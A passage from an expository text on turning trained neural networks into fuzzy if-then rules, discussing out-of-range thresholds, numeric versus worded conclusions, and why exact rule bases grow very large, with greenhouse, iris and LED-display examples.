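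The field's usual measures of rule quality would not reveal this problem. The rule scores well on size because it has only four conditions, and on fidelity because it is an exact translation. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list consistency (whether rules from different training sessions give the same predictions) and completeness (the share of examples that the rules cover), but neither concerns the thresholds. It would be more useful to check how much the degree of each condition changes over the input range. In the iris rule, the degree changes by 0.21 for petal length, 0.08 for sepal length, 0.07 for petal width and 0.01 for sepal width. A reader can learn little about a particular flower from a condition whose degree barely changes, wherever its threshold lies.

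### Shifting the conditions into the range

Capping each threshold at the edge of the input range would be a crude fix, because each threshold determines a weight and changing it changes the network. If we lowered the threshold for sepal width from 137.5 to 4.4 cm, the size of its weight would rise about 31-fold, from 0.016 to 0.5. Capping petal length at 6.9 cm would only double its weight. The weights of the least important inputs would grow the most, and the rules would no longer describe the trained network.

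Castro and colleagues shifted and rescaled the weighted inputs so that the conditions refer to values within the input range. To keep the translation exact, they replaced the i-or with a new operator that undoes the rescaling. The first greenhouse unit shows how this kind of repair works.

The middles of the grower's input ranges are 22.5 degrees and 32.5 percent. We can rewrite the unit's total so that it measures each input from the middle of its range:

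$$0.2T - 0.1M - 3 = 0.2\,(T - 22.5) - 0.1\,(M - 32.5) - 1.75.$$

Both sides are equal for every temperature and moisture. On the right, however, the temperature condition has a degree of 0.5 at 22.5 degrees instead of at zero, and it reaches 0.9 another 11 degrees up. The rule becomes:

- IF temperature is greater than approximately 33.5 i-or moisture is less than approximately 10.5 i-or (constant −1.75), THEN 5.

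Before the shift, the thresholds were 11 degrees and −22 percent. The new thresholds correspond to a very hot day and very dry soil, both of which occur in the grower's data.

The constant is now meaningful too. When temperature and moisture are in the middle of their ranges, both conditions have a degree of 0.5 and have no effect on the i-or. The rule then fires with a strength of $f(-1.75)$, or 0.15, which is its default firing strength before the inputs raise or lower it. A grower can understand that the rule has little effect on a mid-range day and that heat and dryness make it stronger. With the original bias of −3, the default applied to a day with zero degrees and zero moisture, which isn't useful to a grower.

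Using the middle of the range is still a convention, like choosing where to put the bias, but any sensible value in it gives the grower a familiar starting point.

A shift alone cannot repair the iris rule, because the threshold for petal length always lies 14.0 cm beyond the neutral point and the whole range is only 5.9 cm wide. Moving the neutral point to −8 cm and adjusting the constant, for example, would put the threshold at 6 cm, inside the range. But the curve would still be so flat that a petal of 1 cm would satisfy "petal length is greater than approximately 6" to degree 0.80, so the condition would be as misleading as before.

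### Rescaling, and the operator that undoes it

To make the curves steeper, we multiply every shifted contribution by a scale parameter $\lambda$ greater than 1. If $s_i$ is the neutral value of input $i$, the degree of its condition becomes

$$a_i = f\big(\lambda\, w_i\,(x_i - s_i)\big),$$

and its threshold becomes $s_i + 2.2/(\lambda w_i)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the greenhouse thresholds move to 28 degrees and 21.5 percent.

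The i-or would now give the wrong firing strength, because it would add up contributions that are all $\lambda$ times too large. Odds show how to correct this. The condition's odds are $e^{\lambda w_i (x_i - s_i)}$, and the network needs $e^{w_i(x_i - s_i)}$, which is the $\lambda$-th root. So the new operator takes the $\lambda$-th root of each condition's odds before multiplying them. Written in terms of degrees, it is

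$$a_1 * \cdots * a_n = \frac{\prod_i a_i^{1/\lambda}}{\prod_i a_i^{1/\lambda} + \prod_i (1-a_i)^{1/\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the ordinary i-or. To include the default firing strength, we multiply the resulting odds by the odds of the default.

For 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture with $\lambda = 2$, the temperature condition has a degree of 0.953 and odds of 20.1, and the moisture condition has a degree of 0.378 and odds of 0.607. The square roots of these odds are 4.48 and 0.779. The default of 0.15 has odds of 0.174. Multiplying the two square roots by the default's odds gives combined odds of 0.607, or a firing strength of 0.378, the same as the hidden unit's value before the repair.

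If the neutral value is the middle of an input's range, the threshold stays within the range only if its distance from the neutral value is at most $r_i$, half the range's width. This requires $\lambda \ge 2.2/(|w_i|\, r_i)$ for every input, so the input with the least influence determines how large $\lambda$ must be for the whole rule. For the greenhouse unit, $\lambda = 1$ is enough. In the iris rule, petal length requires a $\lambda$ of about 4.7, but sepal width requires 115.

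A scale of 115 makes the condition on petal length nearly a crisp test. Its degree climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between 3.83 and 4.07 cm. At 5 cm it is less than a hundred-millionth short of 1, and at 6 cm it is even closer. A reader would call the condition simply true at both lengths, but the operator takes the 115th root of the odds, which makes the difference between them large enough for the network to use.

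It is better to give up a little exactness here. If we replace the sepal-width condition with its value at the middle of the range, the unit's total changes by at most 0.02 and the firing strength by less than half a percentage point. A scale of 15 is then enough, and the rule reads:

- IF sepal length is greater than approximately 7.6 ∗ petal length is greater than approximately 4.9 ∗ petal width is greater than approximately 2.5 (default firing strength 0.79)

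All the thresholds are now lengths that a real flower could have. The median flower's firing strength is also 0.79, and nearly all of it comes from the default. Someone reading the original rule could mistake that figure for a sign that the flower fits the conditions well.

### What Castro and colleagues obtained

One example was exclusive-or (XOR), a small test problem where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs never exceed 1, so none could reach a threshold of 1.46. The repair helped the reader by lowering that threshold to 0.76. It also raised a threshold of 0.39 to 0.456, which didn't help because 0.39 was already within the inputs' range.

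Their breast cancer network is a more realistic case. It classified all but seven of its 457 training examples correctly (98.468%). It translates exactly into two rules with nine conditions each, so the rules make the same seven mistakes. The percentage measures only how well the network fits its training examples, not how accurate it would be for new patients or whether a doctor could follow the rules. A doctor would have to weigh 18 conditions using an operator that people don't use in ordinary reasoning.

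The operator has drawbacks of its own, and the larger one is that readers need to know $\lambda$. If every condition in the three-condition iris rule goes from mostly false (0.1) to mostly true (0.9), the rule's firing strength rises only from 0.71 to 0.85 with a scale of 15. Most people would expect the rule to go from barely firing to firing almost fully. Readers can no longer tell from the thresholds how weak the conditions are, because that information is now in $\lambda$.

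The value of $\lambda$ also changes how the operator combines scores. The i-or raised two referees' scores of 0.7 to 0.84. With $\lambda = 2$ they combine to 0.7, as if the editor had averaged them, and with $\lambda = 4$ they combine to 0.6, which is lower than either score. The comparison with referees therefore holds only for small values of $\lambda$.

The other drawback is that the operator, unlike the i-or, is not associative, so the result depends on how one groups the conditions. Suppose that two conditions each have a degree of 0.94 and a third has 0.06, with $\lambda = 2$. Combining all three at once gives 0.8, but combining the two high degrees first, and then combining the result with the low one, gives 0.5. A person who works through a long rule one condition at a time, keeping a running result, will therefore get a wrong answer.

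Even so, the shift seems a clear improvement. It loses no exactness, needs no new operator, and gives the constant a meaning. The rescaling is harder to recommend when $\lambda$ has to be large, because it makes the numbers familiar by changing the operator into an unfamiliar one.

### Conditions on a bounded quantity

Mantas and colleagues tried a different way to keep thresholds within bounds, for networks that sort cases into two classes. They wrote one condition per hidden unit, rather than one per input, and each condition concerns how similar the whole input is to the unit's weights. They treated the inputs, together with a constant 1 for the bias, as an arrow and scaled it to length 1. A hidden unit's total is then the length of its weight arrow, $\lVert w \rVert$, times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. They used this cosine to measure similarity, and it always lies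 between −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, and 1, when they point the same way.

However, the thresholds can fall outside the range of possible similarities. In these rules, a similarity of $s$ to a unit with a positive output weight $v$ has the degree $f\big(k\,v\,f(\lVert w \rVert s)\big)$, where $k$ is a large number that makes the decision between the classes sharp. The threshold is the similarity at which this degree equals 0.75. For their XOR network, $k$ is 50, $v$ is 1 and the weight arrow has a length of 60.4. The inner function must equal about 0.022, which happens when $60.4\,s = -3.8$, so the threshold is −0.06. If the arrow had a length of only 3, the threshold would be about −1.27, and no similarity can be that low. Small weights again produce an impossible number, here because finding the threshold requires dividing by the length of the whole weight arrow.

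Even a threshold within bounds may tell the reader little. Both hidden units in the XOR example have a threshold of −0.06, and their weight vectors differ only in the bias component. A reader has to look up the weights to find out what "similar to the second weight vector" means. Mantas and colleagues accept this and analyse the weight vectors as a separate step. In the greenhouse example, the grower would have to compare today's readings with a vector that mixes degrees Celsius, percentages and a constant.

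### Choosing the words before training

All these repairs look for better conditions after the network has been trained. Huang and Xing (2002), in *Extract intelligible and concise fuzzy rules from neural networks*, instead fixed the linguistic terms on each input's range before training. If the curve for "high temperature" lies between 15 and 35 degrees, a rule that uses this term cannot refer to 61 degrees.

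The approach belongs to an older family of designs. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes a neuro-fuzzy classifier from the 1990s whose first layer converts each input into membership values for fuzzy sets. A layer of AND units combines these values, and a layer of OR units combines the results into if-then rules for each class. If the temperature were 30 degrees, the AND units would receive 0.75, its membership value for "high", rather than 30.

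Fixed terms solve the problem only if the rules use them directly. Suppose we feed 0.75, the degree to which the temperature is high, into an ordinary logistic unit with a weight of 1.5 and apply the 1997 translation. The threshold is 2.2 / 1.5, so the condition becomes "the degree to which the temperature is high is greater than approximately 1.47", although no degree exceeds 1. The same arithmetic applies to the later layers of a deep logistic network, whose inputs are the previous layer's outputs and so lie between 0 and 1.

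AND and OR units avoid this because they treat a small weight differently. In the network that *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* proposes, every input already lies between 0 and 1 and every weight between −1 and 1. Before an AND unit multiplies its inputs, it replaces each degree $o$ with

$$o + (1-|w|) - o\,(1-|w|),$$

which is the fuzzy "or" of $o$ and $1-|w|$. A negative weight negates the input first. With a weight of 1, the degree stays as it is, and a false condition brings the whole product to 0. With a weight of 0.05, a false condition counts as 0.95 and lowers the product by only 5%. With a weight of 0, the condition always counts as 1 and has no effect. An unimportant input therefore fades out of the rule, and a person can delete it with little loss. In the 1997 translation, a weight of 0.05 would have produced a threshold of 44.

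However, somebody has to choose the terms, and a poor choice loses information. With "high" starting at 15 degrees and "low" defined as its opposite, the greenhouse network cannot distinguish a night at 10 degrees from one at 14. More terms per input would help, but they multiply the possible combinations. With four inputs, three terms each allow 81 complete if-parts, and five terms allow 625. *Understanding the data* reports that a method Kasabov published in 1996 produced 9 rules with 26 conditions in all for iris when each input had three membership functions, and 104 rules with 368 conditions when each had five. Simply dividing each input into a few bins gives results that are "usually disastrous", according to the notes.

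They recommend looking at the data first. For each measurement, one counts how many flowers of each species fall into each interval and places the terms where the species separate. With few flowers, the counts depend heavily on the width of the intervals, and some intervals stay empty. One can smooth the counts by treating each flower as a small bell curve and drawing additional points from it, or more simply by adding a fraction of each flower to the neighbouring intervals. Terms chosen this way fit the data better than equal divisions do, though they may not match the words a botanist would use. If training can then adjust the terms, they also need limits to keep them in place.

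For a new application, fixing the terms first seems the better of the two remedies. A grower can understand "temperature is high" without knowing a scale parameter, and can check the curve for "high" before training begins. But this remedy can't explain the answers of a logistic network already in use, because it requires training a replacement, and the rules would describe the replacement.

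## Why does a rule conclude with a number instead of a word?

In the 1997 translation, the then-part of a rule is a number because it is one of the network's output weights. Training adjusts these weights until their combined effect is right, without requiring any single weight to make sense by itself. Choosing good words for the inputs doesn't make the then-part easier to read.

### A contribution to a sum

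Suppose a network has two hidden units and no output bias, and its two rules conclude 5 and −4. For some input, the rule that concludes 5 fires at 0.8 and the rule that concludes −4 fires at 0.6. The network adds the contributions:

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-4) = 4 - 2.4 = 1.6.$$

If we averaged by firing strength instead, we would divide 1.6 by 1.4 and get about 1.14. Neither rule's number is close to either result. If the output is water in litres per square metre, "THEN 5" looks like a recommendation of three times the right amount, and "THEN −4" looks like an impossible amount.

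The numbers make sense as changes. The rule that concludes 5 can add at most 5 litres and here adds 4, while the other can take away at most 4 litres and here takes away 2.4. The first rule would be clearer as "THEN add up to 5 litres".

Even the direction of the change is partly a convention. The logistic function satisfies $f(z) = 1 - f(-z)$, so

$$v\,f(z) = v - v\,f(-z).$$

We can therefore negate a rule's if-part without changing the network's output, as long as we also reverse the sign of the rule's conclusion and add the old conclusion to the output bias. In the small greenhouse network, the rule for cool, wet conditions concludes −2 and the output bias is 2. The change turns this into a rule for hot, dry conditions that concludes +2, and the bias becomes 0. At 30 degrees and 35 percent moisture, the new rule fires at 0.269 and adds 0.54 litres. The other rule still adds 1.89 litres,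 so the total is still 2.43 litres.

The new version is easier to read because both rules only add water to a starting amount of zero. The same trick works for any logistic network with one hidden layer. Once every conclusion is positive, the output cannot fall below the output bias.

### Conclusions outside the range of the output

Two rules in the grower's larger rule base conclude 12.9 and 13.1, although the bed never received more than 10 litres. Conclusions like these arise easily when a rule's firing strength barely changes. If the strength ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55 over the whole data set, and the rule must account for a 3-litre difference, its conclusion must be 30. The rule then adds at least 13.5 litres every time, and the bias or other rules must subtract most of that. The small input weights that push thresholds out of range therefore also mean that a rule needs a large conclusion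 to have much effect.

Averaging only partly solves the problem, because the rules' conclusions can still lie far outside the range of the output. Suppose two rules overlap so much that each one's share of the total firing strength varies only between 0.4 and 0.6. To produce 8 litres at one extreme and 2 litres at the other, the rules have to conclude 20 and −10, because 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. A conclusion is sure to resemble a real output only if its rule sometimes fires almost alone.

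Recent systems still fit their conclusions as plain numbers. In *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) train zero-order TSK rules, with a step that moves apart the fuzzy sets on each input. They fit the conclusions by least squares with a penalty on large values. Both measures should help keep the conclusions reasonable, but neither connects a conclusion to a word. Khaled and colleagues describe TSK systems tuned only for performance as similar to black boxes.

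### Turning the sum into an average

People tend to read a rule's conclusion as an amount, which suits a system that averages its conclusions better than one that sums them. To convert the network's sum into an average, we have to make the total firing strength constant, because just dividing the sum by that total would change the output.

A simple way to make the rules' weighted average equal the network's output is to give every rule a partner with the opposite if-part and a conclusion of 0. The firing strengths of each pair add up to 1, so two pairs have a total of 2, and we double the original conclusions to compensate. The rules now conclude 10, −8, 0 and 0, with firing strengths of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Their weighted average is (8 − 4.8) / 2 = 1.6, which matches the network's output. But doubling moves the conclusions further from anything the network would output, and with ten hidden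 units they would be ten times the output weights.

It is better to write a rule for every combination of the if-parts. Let A be the if-part that led to 5 and B the if-part that led to −4, and let "and" mean multiplication:

| If-part | Firing strength | Conclusion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| A and not B | 0.32 | 5 | 1.60 |
| B and not A | 0.12 | −4 | −0.48 |
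| neither | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The firing strengths add up to 1, so the sum of the contributions equals the weighted average, 1.6. Each conclusion is now the output the network would approach if the hidden units were fully on or off. The rule that fires most strongly concludes 1, which is near the answer. Another rule still concludes −4, an impossible amount of water, but its combination of on and off units may never occur in full.

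Kolman and Margaliot's Mamdani rule base has a similar structure, but the number of rules doubles with each added hidden unit. Mantas and colleagues consider an exact rule base of this size too complex to learn much from.

The translated network is additive only in the sense that it computes a plain sum. Kosko (2018), in *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, uses "additive" for systems that add the fired rules and then average the result.

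### Conclusions that are formulas

A first-order TSK rule concludes with a linear formula instead of a single number, but the formula's coefficients can mislead the reader. If the formula for hot days contains "0.2 × temperature", a grower would expect each extra degree on a hot day to add about 0.2 litres, but it may change the output by a very different amount.

Take the earlier fuzzy sets for temperature, where "low" falls from 1 at 15 degrees to 0 at 35 and "high" is its opposite. Here are two sets of conclusions for the same two conditions, with $T$ for the temperature:

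| If-part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| temperature is low | 0.2T − 2 | −0.3T + 5.5 |
| temperature is high | 0.2T − 2 | −0.3T + 15.5 |

Both versions give the same output at every temperature from 15 to 35 degrees. At 25 degrees, for example, the formulas in version 2 give −2 and 8 litres, which average to 3, the same as version 1. Yet a reader could conclude from either formula in version 2 that plants need 0.3 litres less for each extra degree, while the system's output rises by 0.2 litres per degree throughout.

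The explanation is that the firing strengths change with the temperature too. Zhou and Gan (2008), in *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, split the slope of an averaged system into two parts. For one input $x$, it is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_r w_r\,a_r + \sum_r y_r\,\frac{\partial w_r}{\partial x},$$

where $w_r$ is a rule's share of the total firing strength, $a_r$ is the coefficient of $x$ in its formula and $y_r$ is the value of the formula. A reader can find the first sum by looking at the formulas. In version 2 it is −0.3. The other sum comes from the shift of firing strength between rules. The two formulas are always 10 litres apart, and the system moves from the lower one to the higher one over 20 degrees, which adds 0.5 litres per degree. Together they make 0.2.

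A rule's formula therefore describes the system well near that rule if the firing shares hardly change there. It also helps if an input appears in no condition, because the shares then do not depend on that input and the system's slope along it is the average of its coefficients.

Training does not produce readable formulas by default. Yen, Wang and Gillespie (1998), in *Improving the interpretability of TSK fuzzy models*, noted that most learning algorithms minimise only the error of the combined output, so individual formulas may show "erratic local behavior". They proposed also minimising a local error, which compares each rule's own formula with the right answer and weights the difference by the rule's share. In the greenhouse example, if the right answers lie on the line 0.2T − 2, neither version has any overall error. At 25 degrees, the local error is 0 for version 1 and 0.5 × 5² +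 0.5 × 5² = 25 for version 2, so even a slight emphasis on local error would favour version 1.

Overlapping rules can follow a curve more closely when their formulas compensate for each other, so making each formula fit its own region better usually worsens the overall fit. Zhou and Gan addressed this problem by giving the fuzzy sets broader tops and less overlap, so that a single rule dominates most of its region. A further term in the training objective controls how sharp the sets become, because in the extreme they turn into crisp intervals.

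They tested this on ten noisy samples of an artificial signal and measured how far each rule's formula was from the system's output near the rule's centre. The mismatch averaged 0.14, compared with 3.14 for a method that merges similar fuzzy sets. Their overall error was 0.67, compared with 1.21 for the method of Yen and colleagues with a weight of 0.6 on local fit. One artificial signal is limited evidence for ranking the methods, but the poor result for merging fits the greenhouse example, where "low" and "high" are easy to tell apart and the formulas in version 2 are still misleading.

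Rules that describe systems that change over time are even harder to interpret. *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models* (Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith, 2000) compares three linear models of a swinging pendulum that all match its motion near one point away from rest. Taken by itself, one model describes a stable system, while the other two describe unstable ones. An engineer who judges stability from the coefficients could therefore reach opposite conclusions from equally good models.

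Even a correct coefficient can mislead a reader who ignores the constant term. In one state of a car model from the same paper, the throttle coefficient suggests that a driver should open the throttle to slow down. The coefficient is accurate but tiny, and the constant term accounts for nearly all of the car's change in speed.

### Linear rules from a trained network

Setiono, Leow and Thong, in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, extracted rules that conclude with linear formulas from networks that predict quantities. Their method, REFANN, first removes unnecessary inputs and hidden units. It then replaces each remaining hidden unit's tanh function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, with three straight pieces. For each combination of pieces, the simplified network is a linear formula, and REFANN writes one rule for every combination that occurs in the data.

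These rules are crisp, so each formula applies fully inside its own region and not at all outside it. Inside a region, the sum that caused trouble in the greenhouse example is zero, and each coefficient is exactly the slope of the simplified network.

For a data set of 209 computers, pruning left a network with one hidden unit and four inputs, which gave two rules: one formula for less powerful computers and another for more powerful ones. An extra unit of cache memory raises the predicted performance by 0.31 for the less powerful group and by 1.37 for the more powerful group, which is information a buyer could use directly. The rules had an average error of 13.0 on new computers, compared with 11.5 for the network and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression, although the test set contained only 21 computers.

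The formulas still need to be read with care. The one for powerful computers starts with −453, which would be the predicted performance of a machine with no memory, cache or channels. No such machine belongs to this group, and both formulas give about 137 at the boundary between the groups. The cache coefficient also jumps at the boundary because the formulas are straight pieces, whereas the slope of the original network changes gradually and is about 0.83 there.

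The if-parts were originally weighted sums of the four inputs. Setiono and colleagues replaced them with simple tests from C4.5, such as whether maximum memory is at most 24,000 and cache is at most 142. The error on the test computers stayed the same.

On ten data sets, the rules' average error was between 0.1% and 21% higher than the pruned networks'. Setiono and colleagues advise using the network itself for predictions where the relationship is highly nonlinear. They argue that linear conclusions are easy to understand because they resemble traditional regression. That seems right for the two computer formulas, but less convincing for their data on Boston house prices, which needed 67.5 formulas on average.

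### What it costs to use words

The obvious remedy is to round each conclusion to the nearest word. Since the conclusions of a summed system are changes, the words should describe changes too. Suppose the grower uses "large decrease", "small decrease", "no change", "small increase" and "large increase" for −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 litres. The conclusion 5 becomes a large increase and −4 becomes a small decrease. The effect on the output is considerable:

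| Conclusions | Summed output | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and −4 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| large increase (6) and small decrease (−3) | 3.0 | 2.14 |

The summed output almost doubles because both conclusions moved up by 1. Rounding can move a conclusion, and therefore an averaged output, by at most 1.5 here. In a sum, the errors can add up, so 30 rules that each fire at 0.5 could produce an error of up to 22.5 litres. Errors in opposite directions would usually cancel much of that, but a grower cannot rely on it.

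Rounding does less harm if the words are chosen to fit the network's weights. If the conclusions are 4.7, 5.0, 5.3, −3.9 and −4.1, we could let "large increase" mean 5 and "large decrease" mean −4, and no conclusion would move by more than 0.3. Weights do not always form such groups, but training can push them toward it, as in Jin and Sendhoff's weight sharing.

A rule can also conclude with two words. Roubos and Babuška (2003), in *Comments on the Benchmarks*, started with a table of 49 numbers that approximated a function of two inputs. They covered the output range with five overlapping fuzzy sets, from "very small" to "very large", and listed every word that applied to each number to some degree. On the grower's scale, 5 is a large increase to degree 2/3 and a small increase to degree 1/3. If the rule includes these degrees, a reader can recover the 5, because 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5. Without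 them, a reader knows only that the value lies between 3 and 6.

Roubos and Babuška's numeric table was five times as accurate as a similar rule base from other researchers that used words as conclusions. Rounding to words probably explains only part of this difference, since Roubos and Babuška also optimised the positions of the table's entries.

### Fuzzy sets, class labels and confidence

Mamdani conclusions such as "approximately 5" and "approximately −4" can give the same result as plain numbers. If both sets have the same symmetric shape, and we multiply each one by its rule's firing strength before adding them, their centre of gravity is 1.14, the same as the weighted average of 5 and −4. We can attach words to the fuzzy sets, but to preserve the network's output we must first convert its sum into an average. The textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* treats Mamdani systems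 as special cases of TSK systems.

If the network sorts cases into classes, the rules can conclude with the name of a class, but they can easily do so without explaining anything. "IF the network's output is positive, THEN class 1" is accurate, yet Mantas and colleagues acknowledge that a rule base of this kind is no easier to interpret than the network. Their final rule base, the one with similarity conditions, has only two rules, which conclude 1 and −1 for the two classes. The output weights are now in the membership functions of the conditions, so a reader who wants to know how much a hidden unit matters still has to find its weight.

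Class labels also don't show how close a decision was. With the factor of 50 from the XOR example, a network output of 0.1 satisfies the condition for class 1 to degree 0.993, and an output of 1.6 satisfies it to a degree of almost exactly 1.

A confidence value can restore some of this information. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) discuss how to calculate probabilities from rules in their survey of rule extraction. The calculation is short when a network ends in a logistic unit and training has treated its output as a probability. The total of 1.6 from the two-rule example corresponds to a probability of $f(1.6)$, or 83%. The rounded total of 3.0 would give 95%, so the rounding that caused the error in the water example would also overstate a classifier's confidence. The 83% applies to the two rules together, so it would be wrong to print it after either one.

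### What a reader gains from the numbers

Numbers can show differences that words would hide. Roubos and Babuška fitted two first-order rules to experts' ratings of 105 kinds of rice, one for low stickiness and one for high stickiness. The coefficient of flavour is 0.124 in the low-stickiness rule and 0.206 in the high-stickiness rule, so flavour has more influence on the rating of sticky rice. This difference would be hidden if both rules concluded that good flavour brings "a small increase". The comparison is also valid under the slope formula, because flavour appears in neither rule's condition.

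Fuzzy rules are sometimes used where they are not needed. On the same data, a single linear formula predicted the ratings as well as the two rules did, and more accurately than most of the fuzzy models in the literature.

In a classifier, numeric conclusions let a reader work out the margin of a decision. If two rules contribute 4 and −2.4, the total is 1.6, and the second rule, which concludes −4, would have to fire at full strength to bring the total down to 0. A reader could not work this out from "large increase" and "small decrease."

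The most useful conclusion for the grower would probably combine a word with a number, as in "THEN a large increase (up to 5 litres)". The word gives the direction and rough size at a glance, and the number lets the grower check the sum.

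## Why do the rule sets grow so large?

A grower can check a sum of two contributions by hand, but most useful networks have more than two hidden units. The translation by Benítez and colleagues turns a network of moderate size, with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, into 60 rules with 30 conditions each. A reader has to read 1,800 conditions, of which only 600 are different.

The table compares this count with the counts for three other kinds of rule base for the same network. It leaves out the constants that come from the biases.

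| Rule base | Rules | Conditions per rule | Subject of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-or rules | 60 | 30 | one input |
| All-permutations rules | 1,048,576 | 20 | one hidden unit |
| Grid with three linguistic terms per input | about 206 trillion | 30 | one input |
| Similarity rules | 6 | 20 | the whole input, compared with one weight vector |

The grid is the only one of the four that is not an exact translation. Mantas and colleagues designed the similarity rules for networks with one output and two classes, so the figure of 6 is based on treating each output as a separate yes-or-no decision.

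The network contains 683 weights and biases, 620 for the hidden units and 63 for the outputs. The exact translations all use these numbers. The i-or rules repeat them, the all-permutations rules add up the output weights in every possible combination, and the similarity rules refer to a separate list of weights. The number of rules therefore depends far more on how the translation is written than on how complicated the network is.

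### One rule for every combination of hidden units

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, introduced the all-permutations rule base, a set of Mamdani rules that computes the same function as a feedforward network. The four rules that turned a sum into an average in the previous section, for "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither", are a small example. Each rule treats every hidden unit as either on or off, and its conclusion is the output bias plus the output weights of the units that are on. Every combination of on and off units needs its own rule, so two units need 4 rules, three need 8, and 20 need 1,048,576.

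To see why this reproduces the network, imagine that each hidden unit is a biased coin, which lands on "on" with a chance equal to the unit's value $a_h$. If "and" means multiplication, a rule's firing strength is the chance of its combination. These chances add up to 1, so the weighted average of the conclusions is the average total over many tosses. Averages of sums are sums of averages, which gives

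$$\sum_{S}\Big(\prod_{h\in S}a_h\prod_{h\notin S}(1-a_h)\Big)\Big(b_o+\sum_{h\in S}v_h\Big)=b_o+\sum_h v_h\,a_h,$$

where $S$ runs over every possible set of units that are on. The right-hand side is the network's output. In a Mamdani version, the conclusion is a symmetric fuzzy set centred on the same number, such as "approximately 5".

These rules avoid two of the earlier problems. They use an ordinary "and", and each conclusion is a level of the output instead of a contribution to it. But a person reading nonstop at one rule every ten seconds would need about four months to read the rules for 20 hidden units. The conditions are also still about weighted sums of all the inputs.

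In *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines*, Duenyas and Margaliot (2015) extended the method to support vector machines, which classify a new case by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. They consider it an advantage that the number of rules depends on the number of support vectors, but this helps only when there are few support vectors. If each one takes the place of a hidden unit, ten give 1,024 rules.

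### Cutting the number of combinations

*Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2009) has a chapter on rule simplification before the one on extracting knowledge. One obvious way to simplify a rule base is to merge rules that differ only in a hidden unit with a small output weight. If that weight is 0.1, for example, the conclusions of each such pair of rules are 0.1 apart. Replacing each pair with one rule that uses the midpoint halves the number of rules and changes the output by at most 0.05.

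Many combinations also never occur. In a greenhouse network with two inputs, each hidden unit switches from mostly off to mostly on along a straight line in the plane of temperature and moisture. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of the million combinations can be dominant. With 30 inputs this limit disappears, but a data set of 1,000 examples still contains at most 1,000 dominant combinations.

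Deleting all the other rules is safe only if the hidden units are nearly always fully on or fully off. A rule fires at 0.82 if all 20 units match it to degree 0.99, but at only 0.12 if they match it to degree 0.9. The rest of the total is then spread across rules that each look negligible.

The digits on a light-emitting diode (LED) display suit this kind of simplification. The display's seven segments can form 128 patterns, only ten of which are digits. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base*, Kolman and Margaliot (2007) applied their method to a network that recognises these digits and obtained a symbolic description of what it had learned.

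Suppose the network has six hidden units, and so 64 rules. If every unit is fully on or off for a clean digit, each digit fires exactly one rule, and at most ten of the 64 are needed for clean digits. We can then write the conditions in terms of segments. The lower right segment is on in every digit except 2, so "IF the lower right segment is off, THEN 2" is enough to recognise a clean 2. But on a faulty display, this rule would also classify an 8 as a 2 if its lower right segment had failed. A network trained to handle faults uses the other segments as well, so rules that reproduce its behaviour need more conditions.

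Setiono and Tanaka (2010), in *Neural Network Rule Extraction and the LED Display Recognition Problem*, returned to the same task with pruned networks, which had few hidden units and connections but still recognised all ten digits. They extracted crisp rules from these networks and consider them simpler and easier to understand than the earlier fuzzy ones. That seems plausible, since a segment is either on or off and fuzzy conditions add little.

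### Intervals, grids and sloping boundaries

Rule sets also grow because each condition tests only one input, while a network's boundaries can depend on several. The first hidden unit of the small greenhouse network is more on than off when 0.2T − 0.1M − 3 is positive, that is, when the temperature exceeds 15 + 0.5M. Rules with intervals, such as "temperature above 25 and moisture between 18 and 22", can only follow this sloping line in steps. To stay within 1 degree of the line, each step can cover 4 percentage points of moisture, so the grower needs 9 rules for the part of the line that lies in the data. If a third input shifts the boundary by a similar amount, the number rises to about 81, and each further input multiplies it again.

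Palade, Neagu and Patton found that extraction with intervals needed many rules on the iris data. Fuzzy sets can reduce the number because overlapping rules blend into each other and can follow a slope without steps.

Rule sets can grow large even when each input has only two values. Suppose a hidden unit has 30 yes-or-no inputs with equal weights and switches on when at least 15 of them are "yes". If rules can only join conditions with "and", a complete list needs one rule for every choice of 15 inputs, or 155,117,520 rules. The same condition can be written as a single M-of-N rule, "at least 15 of the 30 inputs are yes". M-of-N rules are compact because they use a count, which is close to the sum the network computes.

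*Rules Acquisition from Classic, Deep and Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Averkin and Yaryshev, 2020) describes an early algorithm, KT, that searches for combinations of inputs that push a unit over its threshold. KT takes exponential time, while a later algorithm by Tsukimoto takes polynomial time. But a faster search cannot shorten a list of 155 million necessary rules without approximating them.

A grid of linguistic terms has one rule for each combination of terms, so three terms for each of 30 inputs give $3^{30}$ rules. Most of these rules would describe combinations of inputs that nobody has observed. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) points to the same exponential growth in ANFIS, a system that tunes fuzzy rules with the training methods of neural networks.

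### Networks with several hidden layers

The 1997 derivation covers one hidden layer. For more layers, we can chain rule bases, feeding the outputs of one into the next. Suppose the example network has a second hidden layer of 20 units. The first rule base computes the totals inside these units, using 20 × 20 = 400 rules with 30 conditions each. The second rule base takes these 20 totals as inputs and has 60 rules with one condition each, such as "IF total 7 is greater than approximately 2.2, THEN 1.4".

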